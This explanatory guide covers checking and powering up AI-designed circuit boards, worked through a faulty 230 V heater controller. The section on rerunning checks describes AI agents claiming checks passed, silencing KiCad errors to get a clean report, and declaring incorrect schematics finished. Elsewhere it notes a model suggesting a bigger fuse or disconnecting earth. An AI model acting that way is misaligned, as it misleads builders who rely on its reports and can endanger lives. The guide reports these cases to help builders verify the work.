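A language model can look for faults that nobody has written a rule for. It reads the netlist, the original request and the datasheets, then gives a written opinion, which may differ from one run to the next. A netlist is better input than a picture. Diode, which has its own text-based design language to promote, argues that models reason much better about structured text than about screenshots. ChatGPT's misreading of a student's photograph supports this claim.

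King and colleagues' pcbGPT system runs an electrical rule check (ERC) first because it finds unconnected pins and shorts quickly and reliably. A validating agent then uses the request and the datasheet summaries to look for faults such as missing pull-up resistors, swapped data lines and incompatible voltages.

King and colleagues tested four models on 20 tasks, with five runs of each task per model. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, matched the reference circuit in 90% of its runs. It got every basic and easy task right but only 72% of the hard ones. Experts judged that 115 of the 400 circuits didn't work. The failure rate ranged from 8% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 44% for the weakest model. King and colleagues don't report how many of those 115 circuits the validating agent had approved and how many came from runs that had used up their attempts, so the agent's error rate is unknown.

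Most faults in the failed circuits were ones the validating agent was supposed to find. In 59% of these circuits a support part was missing, unnecessary or of the wrong type, in 40% the connections between sections were wrong, and in 34% a support part had the wrong value. Many circuits had several faults. One task, a 12 V to 5 V regulator, which a heater controller could easily need, failed in 13 of 20 runs, and eight of those 13 circuits had wrong part values.

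DRCY, the commercial system that Dumont and colleagues describe, reviews finished schematics instead of generating them. It works in several steps:

1. An agent divides the parts into groups that work together, such as a regulator with its feedback resistors and capacitors, and finds each part's number.
2. The system searches part libraries and distributors for the datasheets. One agent picks out the useful pages, and another extracts the pin functions, limits and recommended circuits.
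3. A critic scores each extraction out of 10 and can ask for a different source, with up to five attempts. Pin functions make up 40% of the score.
4. Several copies of a reviewing agent examine each group separately and give a verdict on every pin.
5. A consensus agent gives more weight to faults that several reviews found, takes a second look at those that only one found, and resolves contradictions.
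6. A final agent combines faults with the same cause, so that one pair of swapped pins doesn't produce a dozen comments.

Each comment links to the datasheet behind it. A typical ten-page schematic takes less than 20 minutes.

AllSpice, which sells DRCY, gives an example of a fault that DRCY caught in the wiring of a USB isolator, a chip that passes USB signals across an insulating barrier. The designer had connected the speed pin to ground, which selects low speed, but a note on the schematic called for full speed. An ERC would not flag the pin, because the connection is electrically valid. A language model is useful for this kind of fault because finding it requires reading both the datasheet and the note.

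It is unclear how often DRCY succeeds, because Dumont and colleagues, who all work for AllSpice, report neither the share of faults it detects nor how often it raises false alarms. AllSpice's *How hardware engineering teams evaluate DRCY* quotes an unnamed engineer in defence electronics who says that it found problems that trained reviewers had missed. That suggests it is sometimes useful, but an engineer could say the same of a tool that caught only one fault in ten. AllSpice's *Using AI in schematic design reviews* recommends ordinary rule-based software for repeatable checks and DRCY for those that need interpretation.

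Builders can roughly estimate how often an AI reviewer detects faults by planting some in a copy of the schematic. For example, they can swap two feedback resistors, remove the relay's diode and connect the sensor to the wrong supply rail, then see what the reviewer reports. If it misses two of the three, its approval of the real design means little. Catching all three is encouraging but is weaker evidence, because these are textbook faults and the reviewer may still miss less familiar ones.

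### The argument for traceable findings

Daniel Rhodin's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (Electronic Design, November 2026) argues that generative models alone can't check a schematic. Rhodin accepts that they can find errors that rule checkers miss, but says they become an engineering tool only when someone can trace every conclusion to evidence such as the schematic and the parts list. The magazine labels the article as a contribution and associates it with E-Sharp AB, a company that presumably stands to gain if engineers want more than a general-purpose chatbot.

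A warning is easier to act on when it includes the details needed to check it. "The microcontroller may be overstressed" is too vague, but a builder who isn't an expert can take a minute to confirm or reject "The microcontroller's supply pin is on the 12 V net, and the datasheet gives an absolute maximum of 6 V." The builder can then dismiss false alarms before they lead to changes in a good circuit.

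Traceability is much less useful for finding faults that the model never mentions, because an omission leaves no evidence to trace. DRCY gives a verdict on every pin, which helps a little because a reader can see which pins the model considered. These verdicts still won't reveal a missing fuse, because it has no pins in the netlist.

### The heater controller's faults

The table shows whether each of the five checks would catch each fault in the heater controller. "Yes" under SPICE assumes that the builder has suitable models and has set limits. The last column is an estimate for a good current language model, because nobody has published a test of these faults.

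| Fault | ERC | DRC | Datasheet rules | SPICE | Second language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay coil directly on pin 8 | No | No | If a rule covers pin current | Yes | Likely |
| No diode across the coil | No | No | If a rule covers relays | Yes | Likely |
| 12 V supply on the Uno's 5V pin | Depends on the symbols | No | If the net's voltage is known | Yes | Likely |
| Sensor symbol with pins numbered backwards | No | No | If the rule has the right pinout | No | If it reads the datasheet correctly |
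| IRF540 instead of IRL540 | No | No | If a rule covers gate voltage | If the model is for the exact part | Possibly |
| Relay in the neutral wire | No | No | No | No | Likely, if the nets have clear names |
| No thermal cut-out | No | No | No | Only with a stuck relay | Possibly |
| 5 V supply with no isolation | No | No | If a rule covers isolation | No | Likely |
| Mains copper 0.5 mm from low-voltage copper | No | If someone entered the mains distance | No | No | Not from the netlist |

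KiCad's two built-in checks, at their default settings, would probably miss every fault in the table. The SPICE simulation is good at finding faults that destroy parts but poor at finding those that could kill someone, because a dangerous heater circuit can have exactly the voltages and currents its designer intended.

Dumont and colleagues criticise ERC, DRC and simulation for catching only the problems that an engineer has anticipated. This limitation matters less for mains circuits, because their worst mistakes are well known. A builder can label each net as mains or low-voltage and run a short script that lists every part connected to both. For the correct heater controller, the script should list only the relay. A language model can write the script, but the builder should first test it on a deliberately broken copy of the design.

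### Errors that the designer and the checker share

More reviews help only if they can fail independently. Suppose each review has a 60% chance of finding a certain fault. Three independent reviews would all miss it 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. But if all three rely on the same datasheet summary, and that summary is wrong about the relevant pin 5% of the time, causing them all to miss the fault, the chance of a miss rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.064 = 11%. Adding more reviews that use the same summary could not bring it below 5%.

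Zou and colleagues audited 482 pins and found that about 7% of the roles assigned by the language model were wrong. After people corrected them, about 1% were still wrong. A hobbyist who asks a chatbot to summarise a datasheet usually has nobody to make those corrections.

In pcbGPT, the designing model and the validating agent can draw on the same stored summary of a datasheet. If that summary lists the TMP36's pins in the wrong order, the designer will wire the sensor backwards and the validator will find that the wiring agrees with the summary. DRCY has a critic to catch poor extractions, but its four scores mostly measure completeness, so a complete summary with two pins swapped could score well.

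Using the same model to design and review a circuit creates a similar problem. King and colleagues did this in all their tests, and DRCY uses Anthropic's models by default, so Claude may review a circuit it also designed. If a model leaves out a relay's diode because it wrongly treats the diode as unnecessary, it will probably make the same mistake when it reviews the circuit. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier design reasoning but doesn't correct the underlying error.

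A model from another company is a better reviewer than the model that designed the circuit. Traceformer, a checking service described by wafflesfreak in *Show HN*, lets users choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The reviewer should get the manufacturer's original datasheet for the exact part number, without the designer's notes, and list each pin's function before it sees the netlist. Models from different companies have still learned from many of the same tutorials, so their errors will overlap somewhat. A SPICE simulation or a fixed rule is more independent, provided the model that designed the circuit didn't supply the numbers for it.

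### Why the builder should rerun the checks

An agent's message that all checks passed is text the model wrote, and it may be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone. The agent may have moved a wire after running the ERC, run the check on a different copy of the file, or read a report with 12 warnings and judged them harmless. In the Snorkel AI test, the agent declared five incorrect schematics finished.

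*AI Reviews That Read Nothing* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a similar problem in software. Mikhalev uses AI to review packaged programs, and found that for about a third of them the AI would have had no evidence to read at the next review. A reader can't necessarily tell a verdict reached without evidence from one based on a careful examination. A circuit review can fail in the same way if a datasheet doesn't download and the model relies on its memory of the part.

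An agent can also get a clean report without fixing the circuit. KiCad lets users exclude individual errors, downgrade a type of error to a warning or turn it off completely. Adding a "power flag" to a net makes the ERC treat it as having a power source, even if it doesn't, and a "no connect" mark suppresses the error for an unused pin. Experienced designers rely on all of these for legitimate reasons, so the builder needs to check why each one is there.

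Rerunning the checks takes a few minutes. The builder opens the project in KiCad, runs the ERC and DRC on the files that will go to the factory, and displays the excluded errors as well as the active ones. The DRC has an option to compare the board with the schematic, which catches a layout the agent made from an older schematic. Before rerunning a simulation, the builder should confirm the part values and limits. If any of these checks leads to a change, the builder has to export the factory files again before placing the order.

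## Reviewing the schematic, then powering the first board

Even when a circuit passes every automatic check, someone still has to decide whether it is right and safe. Diode compares reviewing another engineer's board to reconstructing what that engineer intended, because much of the intent isn't recorded in the file. It may depend on a datasheet the engineer read three weeks earlier, or on an assumption that a connector matches a particular cable. With a language model's design, there may be no engineer to ask, so the reviewer works from the written request and the datasheets.

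### The review, step by step

The reviewer needs the request, the netlist, the parts list and the manufacturer's datasheet for each part. They start with the broad questions, because checking a relay's pins is wasted effort if it is the wrong relay.

1. Write down the requirements and the worst thing the device could do. For the heater controller, the requirements include the mains voltage, the heater's power and whether its case is metal, and the worst outcome is a death or a house fire. Vague words need settling here too. Electronic Specifier describes a pocket audio recorder with "real-time transcription", which could mean processing speech in the device, on a phone or on a distant server. A schematic can connect every part correctly and still leave that choice open.
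2. Confirm that each part exists and is the exact variant. Search a distributor for the full part number, including the letters at the end, which usually identify the package. The schematic symbol, the pads on the board and the parts list must all match that number.
3. Trace every supply rail from source to load. Write the voltage on each net, follow it through each fuse, switch and regulator, and add up what the parts draw. Use peak currents, since a short burst from a radio can pull a rail too low even when the average looks comfortable.
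4. Compare every pin with the datasheet. Start from the datasheet's pin table and look for each pin in the netlist, because a pin that the model forgot may not be in the netlist at all.
5. Check voltage, current and heat against the limits. Each part should stay within its recommended operating range with the supply at its highest and the room at its hottest.
6. Check polarity, protection parts and isolation. Find the marked end of each diode and electrolytic capacitor, then look for fuses and other parts that the circuit would run without. List every part with pins on both the mains side and the low-voltage side, and check its insulation rating.
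7. Ask what happens if each critical part fails. A part is critical if its failure could lead to the worst outcome from the first step. Imagine it open, then shorted. For a microcontroller, imagine the program frozen with each output on, then off.
8. Record the evidence for each decision. Keep a line for every connection, including the correct ones, with the datasheet page or safety rule that settled it.

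Predictable Designs' *6 Hardware Decisions You Should NEVER Trust AI to Make* gives a good reason to do the last step, even though it is tedious and many people will want to skip it. Experienced reviewers tell you what they checked, so you can tell whether a lack of comments on the power supply means they found no problems there. An AI review usually lists its findings without showing what it covered. If a human reviewer keeps no record, the builder likewise can't tell whether a part that goes unmentioned was checked.

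### What to require from the model

The heater controller has 35 connections, which one person can review in an afternoon. Dumont and colleagues describe moderately complex boards with hundreds of components across dozens of schematic pages, and nobody can review one of those quickly from a bare netlist. A model can save the reviewer a lot of time if the user also asks it for the reasons behind the design. For the heater controller, part of the answer might look like this.

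| Connection | Purpose | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uno pin 8 to MOSFET gate, through 220 Ω | Turns the relay on | IRL540 datasheet, on-resistance with 5 V at the gate | The Uno's outputs reach 5 V |
| MOSFET gate to ground, through 10 kΩ | Keeps the heater off until the program starts | Microcontroller datasheet, state of the pins after a reset | None |
| Sensor pin 1 to Uno 5V | Powers the sensor | TMP36 datasheet, pin drawing, seen from below | Three-legged package |
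| Fused live to relay common contact | Brings the heater's current to the contacts | Relay datasheet, contact rating at 250 V AC | 230 V mains, 1 kW heater |

A stated purpose makes some faults obvious. If two rows give the same Uno pin different jobs, the reviewer can see the conflict without knowing anything about the chip. An unexplained purpose such as "improves stability" may mean the model copied the part from another circuit.

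The evidence column should give the page as well as the document, and the reviewer has to open that page, because a neatly formatted answer can still be wrong. Predictable Designs describes someone who built a latch, a circuit that holds a signal on or off until something changes it, exactly as an AI had instructed. It didn't work, and after days of adjusting part values, the builder asked the AI to rework the design. The AI returned the same wrong circuit in a more polished answer, with pin tables and a check mark beside every step. An engineer at the company found the problem by simulating the circuit, and the product turned out to need a different type of latch. Predictable Designs sells advice to people developing hardware, so it benefits when they distrust AI, but the story is easy to believe.

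The model also needs a way to report when it has no evidence. King and colleagues' system reports a part as unavailable if it can't extract the part's datasheet, and the designing model can then choose another. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can ask it to write "datasheet not found" instead of giving a pinout from memory.

The list of assumptions is the part a non-expert can check best. A beginner may not know why a heater needs an earth wire but can see whether its case is metal. Electronic Specifier recommends that a generated schematic also come with a list of open issues, main risks and any physical constraints, such as the clear space an antenna needs.

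It also helps to ask for the circuit in small blocks. Qiu and colleagues split their boards into modules because asking for the whole netlist at once often leads to gaps in the logic and invented content. The best blocks are those somebody has already built, such as a ready-made sensor module or the circuit on a manufacturer's demonstration board. But they are proven only under the conditions of that earlier use, so a relay driver that has worked for years with an 80 mA coil is untested at 500 mA.

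### How companies divide the work

Companies that make boards from AI drafts rely heavily on proven circuit blocks and have a person decide whether to manufacture. At Diode, according to Ur Rehman, a model turns the first discussions with a customer into a structured specification. Claude then searches an internal library for suitable blocks and joins them into a draft. Each block comes with a tested layout and notes from earlier projects, and some have been through environmental testing and volume production. Software simulates parts of the draft and checks the netlist. People then review the design and integrate the layout, and an engineer signs off on every board.

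Diode also has a public library, for which a model drafted roughly 250 reference designs in two weeks, or about 25 per working day. The designs went through software checks and then human review, but Ur Rehman doesn't report how many faults the reviewers found. Few of the circuits can have been built and tested in those two weeks. They are probably good starting points, but a builder shouldn't trust them as much as the blocks in the internal library.

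Diode has an AI reviewer that can give a second opinion on a design; it can read design files but not change them. It found 22 bugs in a board that the company comma.ai had deliberately filled with faults as a hiring test (a screenshot of the results shows 24). Diode accepts that the tool can miss things and doesn't replace laboratory tests, certification or final sign-off. Asnaghi, Khazan and Elmgren, who also write for Diode, name radio circuits, power delivery and high-speed routing as areas where models still make mistakes. Most hobby boards have no high-speed tracks but all have a power supply, so a reviewer with limited time should spend much of it checking the power supply.

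Other companies divide the work between software and engineers differently. For the 5,000 W converter that Zou and colleagues had built, their system produced the schematic but did not handle layout or manufacture. Quilter's software starts from a schematic and produces the layout, which engineers then clean up. *Cleaning Up* (Nesterenko, 2025) reports working boards after 38.5 hours with no remakes. That figure presumably includes only hours of work, since a factory needs days to make a board. Quilter, which sells the software, chose the project.

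Celus, which also sells design software, builds circuits from blocks that chip manufacturers have validated. On a Siemens podcast, its representative insisted that the engineer must take responsibility for every decision, and Tobias Pohl of Celus takes the same position in Electronic Design's *AI as a Copilot Keeps Engineers in Control of Electronics Design* (2026). A hobbyist can copy most of these arrangements by using ready-made modules and free checking software, but has to find an engineer to take that responsibility.

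### A faulty heater controller under review

Suppose a model designs a controller for a 230 V, 1 kW heater and supplies its purposes, references and assumptions. The draft has nine faults, even though the netlist looks complete and the heater turns on and off in the model's description.

| Review step | Fault in the draft | What settles it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | No earth wire, because the model assumed a plastic case | Safety rule: metal that people can touch must not become live after one fault | Earth the metal case |
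| Exact part | IRF540 MOSFET | IRF540 datasheet: on-resistance stated with 10 V at the gate | IRL540 |
| Supply rails | Relay coil powered from the Uno's 5V pin, with the Uno on USB | Relay datasheet: coil current of 500 mA; Uno's USB fuse: about 500 mA | Separate 5 V supply, at least 1 A |
| Pins | Sensor's ground on pin 1 and supply on pin 3 | TMP36 datasheet: supply on pin 1, ground on pin 3 | Swap them |
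| Limits | Relay contacts rated at 3 A | Relay datasheet: contact rating at 250 V AC, against the heater's 4.3 A | Relay with a higher contact rating |
| Polarity | Diode across the coil has its stripe towards the MOSFET | Diode datasheet: the stripe marks the end that blocks current from the positive supply | Turn the diode round |
| Protection | Relay in the neutral wire | Safety rule: the switch must disconnect live, so the heater is dead when off | Move the relay to the live wire |
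| Failure of critical parts | Thermal cut-out in series with the relay coil | Safety rule: one failed part must not cause a fire | Put the cut-out in the heater's own circuit |
| Evidence | 10 A fuse, with internal wire rated at 6 A | Wire manufacturer's current rating | 5 A fuse |

The missing earth wire is easy to find because the model's output lists the assumption that the heater has a plastic case, and the owner can see that the case is metal. If the output had left the assumption out, the reviewer would have had to notice that the wire was missing.

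The wrong MOSFET takes more care to catch, because the IRF540 exists, is in stock and has the right pins. The problem is that its datasheet gives the transistor's resistance when fully on only for 10 V at the gate, and the Uno supplies 5 V. A reviewer who reads only the gate threshold, listed as 2 to 4 V, may conclude that 5 V is enough. But the threshold is the voltage at which the transistor passes just 0.25 mA, and the coil needs 2,000 times that.

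The reviewer finds the supply fault by tracing the supply path from the positive end of the coil back through the Uno's 5V pin and the USB fuse to the computer. The coil draws 500 mA and the Uno about 50 mA, which together exceed what the fuse allows. The circuit might still work for a short test before the fuse cuts it off.

The sensor's middle pin is the output in both the correct and the incorrect arrangement, so a reviewer who checks only the signal connection will miss the mistake. Relay datasheets often list several contact ratings, and the reviewer may pick the wrong one. The rating that applies here is for alternating current at mains voltage with a heating load.

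The schematic passes the isolation check. Only the relay has pins on both sides of the isolation barrier, and its datasheet should describe the insulation between coil and contacts as suitable for separating mains from parts people can touch.

The reviewer then supposes that the relay's contacts have welded together and asks what else could stop the heater. Nothing in the draft can, so the cut-out has to move into the heater's own circuit.

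Keeping a record exposes faults like the choice of fuse. The model gave the fuse's purpose as "protects the circuit" and cited no evidence. A reviewer who looks for that evidence finds only one relevant figure, the wire's 6 A rating, and a 10 A fuse would let that wire overheat.

### Build, correct or reject

A design is ready to build when evidence supports every connection and no safety question is open. Faults are worth correcting if they are local and the right answers are in the datasheets. The reviewer should reject the design if it rests on a wrong idea about the device, or if the reviewer can't settle a safety question. A large number of faults is also a reason to reject, because a reviewer who found nine has probably missed some.

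The right decision for this draft is to correct the low-voltage half and reject the mains half. The low-voltage half needs only routine changes to a part number, two pins and a diode. In the mains half, the relay, cut-out, earth and fuse are all wrong, which suggests that the model designed it to switch a heater and made little allowance for faults. Someone experienced with mains equipment should redesign that half, or the owner can buy a certified switch instead.

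The corrected half needs another full review, because a correction can create new requirements. Giving the coil its own supply fixes the overloaded USB fuse, but the two supplies then need a shared ground, or the Uno can't control the MOSFET. DRCY has a mode that examines only the changed pages of a schematic, which saves time on a large design. For a small one, it's better to read everything again.

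Approval also applies to only one version of the netlist. EconoTimes reports that while laying out the speakerphone for Anthropic, Claude moved some signals to other pins of the chip to make room for the copper tracks. This is normal and useful, but the builder needs to check each new pin against the datasheet. The builder should also compare the final netlist with the approved one before ordering. If the low-voltage half fits on a breadboard, building it there first costs little.

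### Checks before the power goes on

A careful power-up can catch assembly mistakes as well as faults that the review missed. But it is a backup, and a builder shouldn't treat it as a reason to shorten the review.

The first check is to look at the board. *Debugging power-supply startup issues* (Taylor and Manack, 2015) recommends confirming that every part is present and correct, that no resistors or capacitors have been swapped, and that square chips are not rotated by a quarter or half turn. SparkFun's *The Moment of Truth* adds checking for solder bridges and small balls of solder between neighbouring pins. A commenter on it recalled that about 99% of the faults in one workplace's boards were visible on close inspection. However, those boards had a design that was known to be good, and inspecting a board for assembly faults will not reveal errors in its schematic.

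Next, the builder measures the resistance between each supply rail and ground with the power disconnected. A few ohms usually means a short. SparkFun hopes for more than 10 kΩ on a healthy board, Applied EE's *Common Bring-Up Failures & Recovery* gives about the same for a typical 3.3 V rail, and Bauer Group expects well over 100 kΩ on its own board. Altium points out that resistors between a rail and ground lower the reading, so the right figure depends on the circuit. A ready-made board such as the Uno is easiest to compare with a second one that works.

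Measuring between rails is also worthwhile. A second SparkFun reader twice accidentally joined a 12 V input to the 5 V rail beside it with solder, and lost a microcontroller each time. On the heater controller, the meter should show no connection between any mains terminal and any low-voltage net. That doesn't prove the isolation is safe, because the meter applies only a few volts, and a 0.5 mm gap that might break down in a mains surge would also pass.

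If a reading is wrong, Bauer Group's instruction is to stop, fix the fault and repeat all the checks.

### One section at a time

For the first power-up, the builder needs a bench supply with an adjustable current limit. The supply holds the set voltage unless the circuit would draw more than the limit, in which case it lowers the voltage to keep the current at the limit. SparkFun recommends setting the limit a little above what the circuit should draw, so the builder must first estimate that current. UCB-BAR's *Example Initial Test Procedure for Chip Testing*, from a research group at Berkeley, gives an expected current for each supply of a four-core processor. The figures are less than 10 mA for the input and output pins and less than 200 mA for the digital core.

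The low-voltage half of the heater controller consists of the sensor, the Uno and the relay driver. The builder tests each one separately at 5 V.

| Section under test | Expected current | Limit | What a much higher current suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor | Less than 0.05 mA | 10 mA | Supply and ground swapped |
| Uno, with no USB cable | About 50 mA | 100 mA | Short circuit or damaged chip |
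| Relay driver, gate at 0 V | Almost none | 50 mA | MOSFET damaged or connected backwards |
| Relay driver, gate at 5 V | 500 mA | 600 mA | Diode across the coil backwards |

For the last test, the builder connects the 220 Ω resistor to the 5 V supply instead of to pin 8, so a wiring mistake can't reach the Uno. Testing the parts separately also allows much lower current limits. With a 10 mA limit, a reversed sensor takes only about a hundredth of a watt and should survive. If the builder powered everything together with a 650 mA limit, the sensor could burn while the total current still looked normal.

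Some guides recommend raising the voltage slowly. Texas Instruments (2006) tells users of one of its power-supply test boards to wear safety glasses, set a current limit and begin at 0 V. Cadence also prefers a slow rise, because a sudden start can make a regulator's output overshoot and damage the parts it feeds. SparkFun instead sets the full voltage and relies on the current limit. Either method should be fine for the Uno. Some chips need their rails to come up in a certain order, so the method for those depends on the datasheet.

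After powering a section, the builder measures its voltages before connecting the next one. This is the best chance to catch a regulator with the wrong feedback resistors, because nothing expensive is connected to it yet. On a finished board, the builder can test the regulator separately only if the schematic includes a removable link between it and its load. A pad for a zero-ohm resistor is enough, and the reviewer can ask the model to add one. The builder can also measure the section's current by connecting a multimeter in place of the link, as Applied EE's *Power-First Validation* describes.

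Takeshi Takatsudo's power board shows why it helps to test a board's sections separately. The first two versions both failed at the circuit that requests power over USB-C, so the regulators after it had never run. In *v3 Bring-Up & Test Procedure*, Takatsudo plans to feed 15 V directly to the third version's regulators and test them separately. The board must meet criteria at each stage before the next stage gets power.

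The builder connects loads last. Once the sensor, Uno and relay driver work together, and with still no mains voltage anywhere in the circuit, the builder runs the program and uses a multimeter to confirm that the relay's contacts close and open at the right temperatures. It's also sensible to unplug the sensor and reset the Uno during this test to check that the relay opens both times.

### What a current limit protects

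A current limit protects against heat from short circuits. If the diode across the relay coil is backwards, the supply reaches its 600 mA limit and its voltage drops to about 1 V. The diode then gives off about half a watt of heat, which it can withstand, and the relay stays open. Applied EE describes the same signs for any shorted rail, where the supply reaches its limit at once and the voltage falls almost to zero. Nothing has burnt, so the builder can switch off the supply and look for the fault.

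The current limit doesn't protect the board from excess voltage. If someone leaves the supply at 12 V and connects it to the Uno's 5V pin, the voltage can puncture the insulation inside the microcontroller even when very little current flows. The builder should set the voltage and check it with a multimeter before connecting the board.

Small parts can also fail below the current limit. When the Uno draws 50 mA from a supply limited to 100 mA, the other 50 mA can flow through one shorted output pin, which is more than the pin can safely carry. Most bench supplies also have an output capacitor that discharges into the circuit before the limit takes effect. Connecting the board before switching on the output reduces this problem.

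The bench supply's current limit doesn't apply to a battery on the board, so the battery should stay disconnected until the rest of the circuit works. The limit also can't protect against a circuit that behaves dangerously at normal current, such as a heater controller that never switches off.

The current limit can be too low for a good board to start. Switching regulators draw more current as their input voltage falls, so if the limit takes effect while one is starting, the voltage may never rise far enough for it to run. The builder can raise the limit in small steps if the resistance checks found no problems and nothing is getting warm.

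People without a bench supply sometimes switch the power on briefly and feel for hot parts. SparkFun's writer considers this better than nothing but quotes a former lab partner, who said "you can't outrace electrons". An adjustable supply costs about as much as two or three Unos and is probably worth buying for anyone who plans to build more than one AI-designed circuit.

### Mains power, and when to stop

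None of these bench methods protects a person from the mains. People usually rely on residual-current devices and isolation transformers for that, but neither protects against every shock.

A residual-current device limits how long a shock lasts but not how strong it is. Someone who touches live and earth at 230 V may receive 170 mA until the device switches off, which should take no more than about 40 milliseconds at that current. That is usually short enough to prevent ventricular fibrillation, though the shock will hurt and may make the person fall or jerk a hand into something else. The builder should press the device's test button before relying on it. Even a working device can't detect a shock between live and neutral.

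An isolation transformer supplies mains voltage through two separate coils, so neither output wire is connected to earth. A person who touches one of the wires and a radiator does not complete a circuit and gets at most a slight tingle. Touching both wires is as dangerous as it would be without the transformer. If a fault or the earthed clip of an oscilloscope connects one output wire to earth, the other becomes dangerous to touch without warning.

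Using an isolation transformer with a residual-current device can give less protection than people expect. If a person completes a circuit on the transformer's output side, the currents on its input side still balance, so a residual-current device in the wall socket won't cut the power. A variable transformer is also easy to mistake for an isolation transformer, but most have a single coil and provide no isolation.

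An experienced person would begin with the heater controller unplugged, confirm that the earth pin connects to the metal case, and apply about 500 V from an insulation tester between the mains wiring and everything a person can touch. The first mains test might then have a 60 W incandescent bulb in series with the live wire and the heater disconnected. The bulb stays dark if all is well and lights if there is a short circuit. It limits the current to about 0.26 A, which prevents a fire but is still more than enough to kill someone. They would connect the heater only after this test, then close the enclosure and watch the controller through several heating cycles and a deliberate trip of the thermal cut-out.

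Anyone who couldn't do those tests without instructions from a chatbot should stop before powering the mains half. They can still build and test the low-voltage half, then pass the project to someone qualified or use a certified switch and cut-out. The builder should also stop if a task involves putting a hand or a meter probe into an open enclosure while it is plugged in, or if they can't explain a measurement. If a fuse blows or a residual-current device trips, a model may suggest a larger fuse, a different socket or disconnecting the earth. Any of these may get the heater running, but the builder should unplug it and ask an electrician to find the fault.

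## How far human review can be relied on, and who answers for the design

Powering up a mains circuit carefully can't show that it will stay safe after a part fails, so that judgement rests with whoever reviewed the schematic. In 2023, Jansen advised that an expert should vet every device a language model designs, and that nobody should use such a device for a safety-critical purpose. Jansen reasoned that the models' errors are hard to predict and simulators cover too few parts to catch them. Even experienced engineers sometimes destroy components by accident.

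The first piece of advice depends on an expert finding most of the faults. The second keeps the faults the expert misses away from anything that could hurt someone. We can't tell from Jansen's project how many faults an expert would miss. An expert corrected the six unusual devices before anyone built them, but a working prototype may still contain a fault that matters only when something breaks.

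### How many faults reviewers find

No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted faults engineers find in AI-designed schematics. The closest large body of evidence comes from software, where researchers since the 1970s have counted the defects people find by reading code.

The share of defects that reviewers find varies widely between studies. In 1976, inspectors at IBM found 82% of the known defects in one product, according to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), but that figure excludes defects nobody ever found. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collects results from many older studies, ranging from 8.5% to 92.7% with an average of 34%. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) cites a higher average of 57%, but the reviewers in its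 own experiment found only 35% to 43%.

Inspectors also miss some kinds of fault more often than others. In the only study in the survey that broke inspection results down by type, they missed 29% of calculation errors but 53% of interface errors, which occur where one part of a program connects to another. A wrong connection in a circuit is most like an interface error.

Giving reviewers a checklist didn't help in the 2009 experiment. Reviewers with a checklist found 35% of the defects and those without one found 43%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Earlier research described in the 2020 paper found that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found, and that changing the procedure made almost no difference. A builder should therefore put more effort into finding a good reviewer than into writing a better checklist. The step-by-step schematic review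 is still worth following because it requires the reviewer to open each datasheet and leaves a record.

The percentages from software reviews don't transfer directly to circuits. A circuit reviewer can check each pin against a datasheet, while programs rarely come with such a definite reference. A small circuit also has few enough connections to check them all, so a patient reviewer could find much more than 34% of wrong pinouts and voltages. Missing parts are harder to spot, because a relay's datasheet won't show that the heater needs a thermal cut-out. Programmers also have later tests to catch what a review misses, but a heater controller with no cut-out passes such tests. The finding most likely to apply to circuits too is that competent reviewers miss a lot and differ greatly from one another.

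### People reviewing AI output

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages with planted errors. Although the doctors were checking material from their own field, they caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. An engineer who spends an afternoon on one circuit should do better, since doctors presumably read such messages quickly.

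Zou and colleagues had an engineer judge 300 schematics to test their software. They treated the engineer's verdicts as the truth, so their study does not supply the missing experiment on human review. If the engineer and the software both overlooked a reversed diode, the researchers counted the design as correct.

Accounts of successful collaboration have a similar gap. In *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), a physicist working on a particle detector with an AI caught a calculation that was wrong by a factor of two, a circular argument and several unsuitable choices of technology. This is good evidence that an expert was necessary, but not that one expert was enough, because nobody knows how many errors the physicist missed.

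Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to compare the answers that GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku gave to ten course questions on digital logic, the circuits that count and process ones and zeros. On the first seven questions, none of the models matched the official solution, yet the students called a wrong answer correct in 68% of their judgements. The models often identified the general type of circuit but described its textbook version rather than the unusual wiring in the diagram. Their explanations were fluent and consistent, which the students seem to have taken as a sign of accuracy.

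The 68% figure probably overstates the danger. Another language model did the grading and gave no partial credit. On two of the seven questions, the models designed circuits that did the required job but broke the question's wiring rules. The students also had no datasheet or test equipment. Still, they had all taken or were taking a course on the subject, so they knew more than many people who ask a chatbot for a circuit.

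Telling reviewers that a machine did the work may not make them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals reviewing four short programs. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. The participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length, which suggests they didn't read it any more closely. The researchers had planted faults to make the task realistic but didn't score who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

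### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels that an AI had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewing a circuit takes much more effort than accepting the model's answer, since confirming one pin may mean finding the right page of a long datasheet.

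Other research suggests that automation bias is weaker among experts who care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. All four studies that found no bias gave experts realistic tasks.

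Experts are also prone to automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) put its frequency among pathologists at about 7%, even though using the AI improved their performance overall. The bias wasn't more frequent under time pressure, but there were too few cases to rule out an effect.

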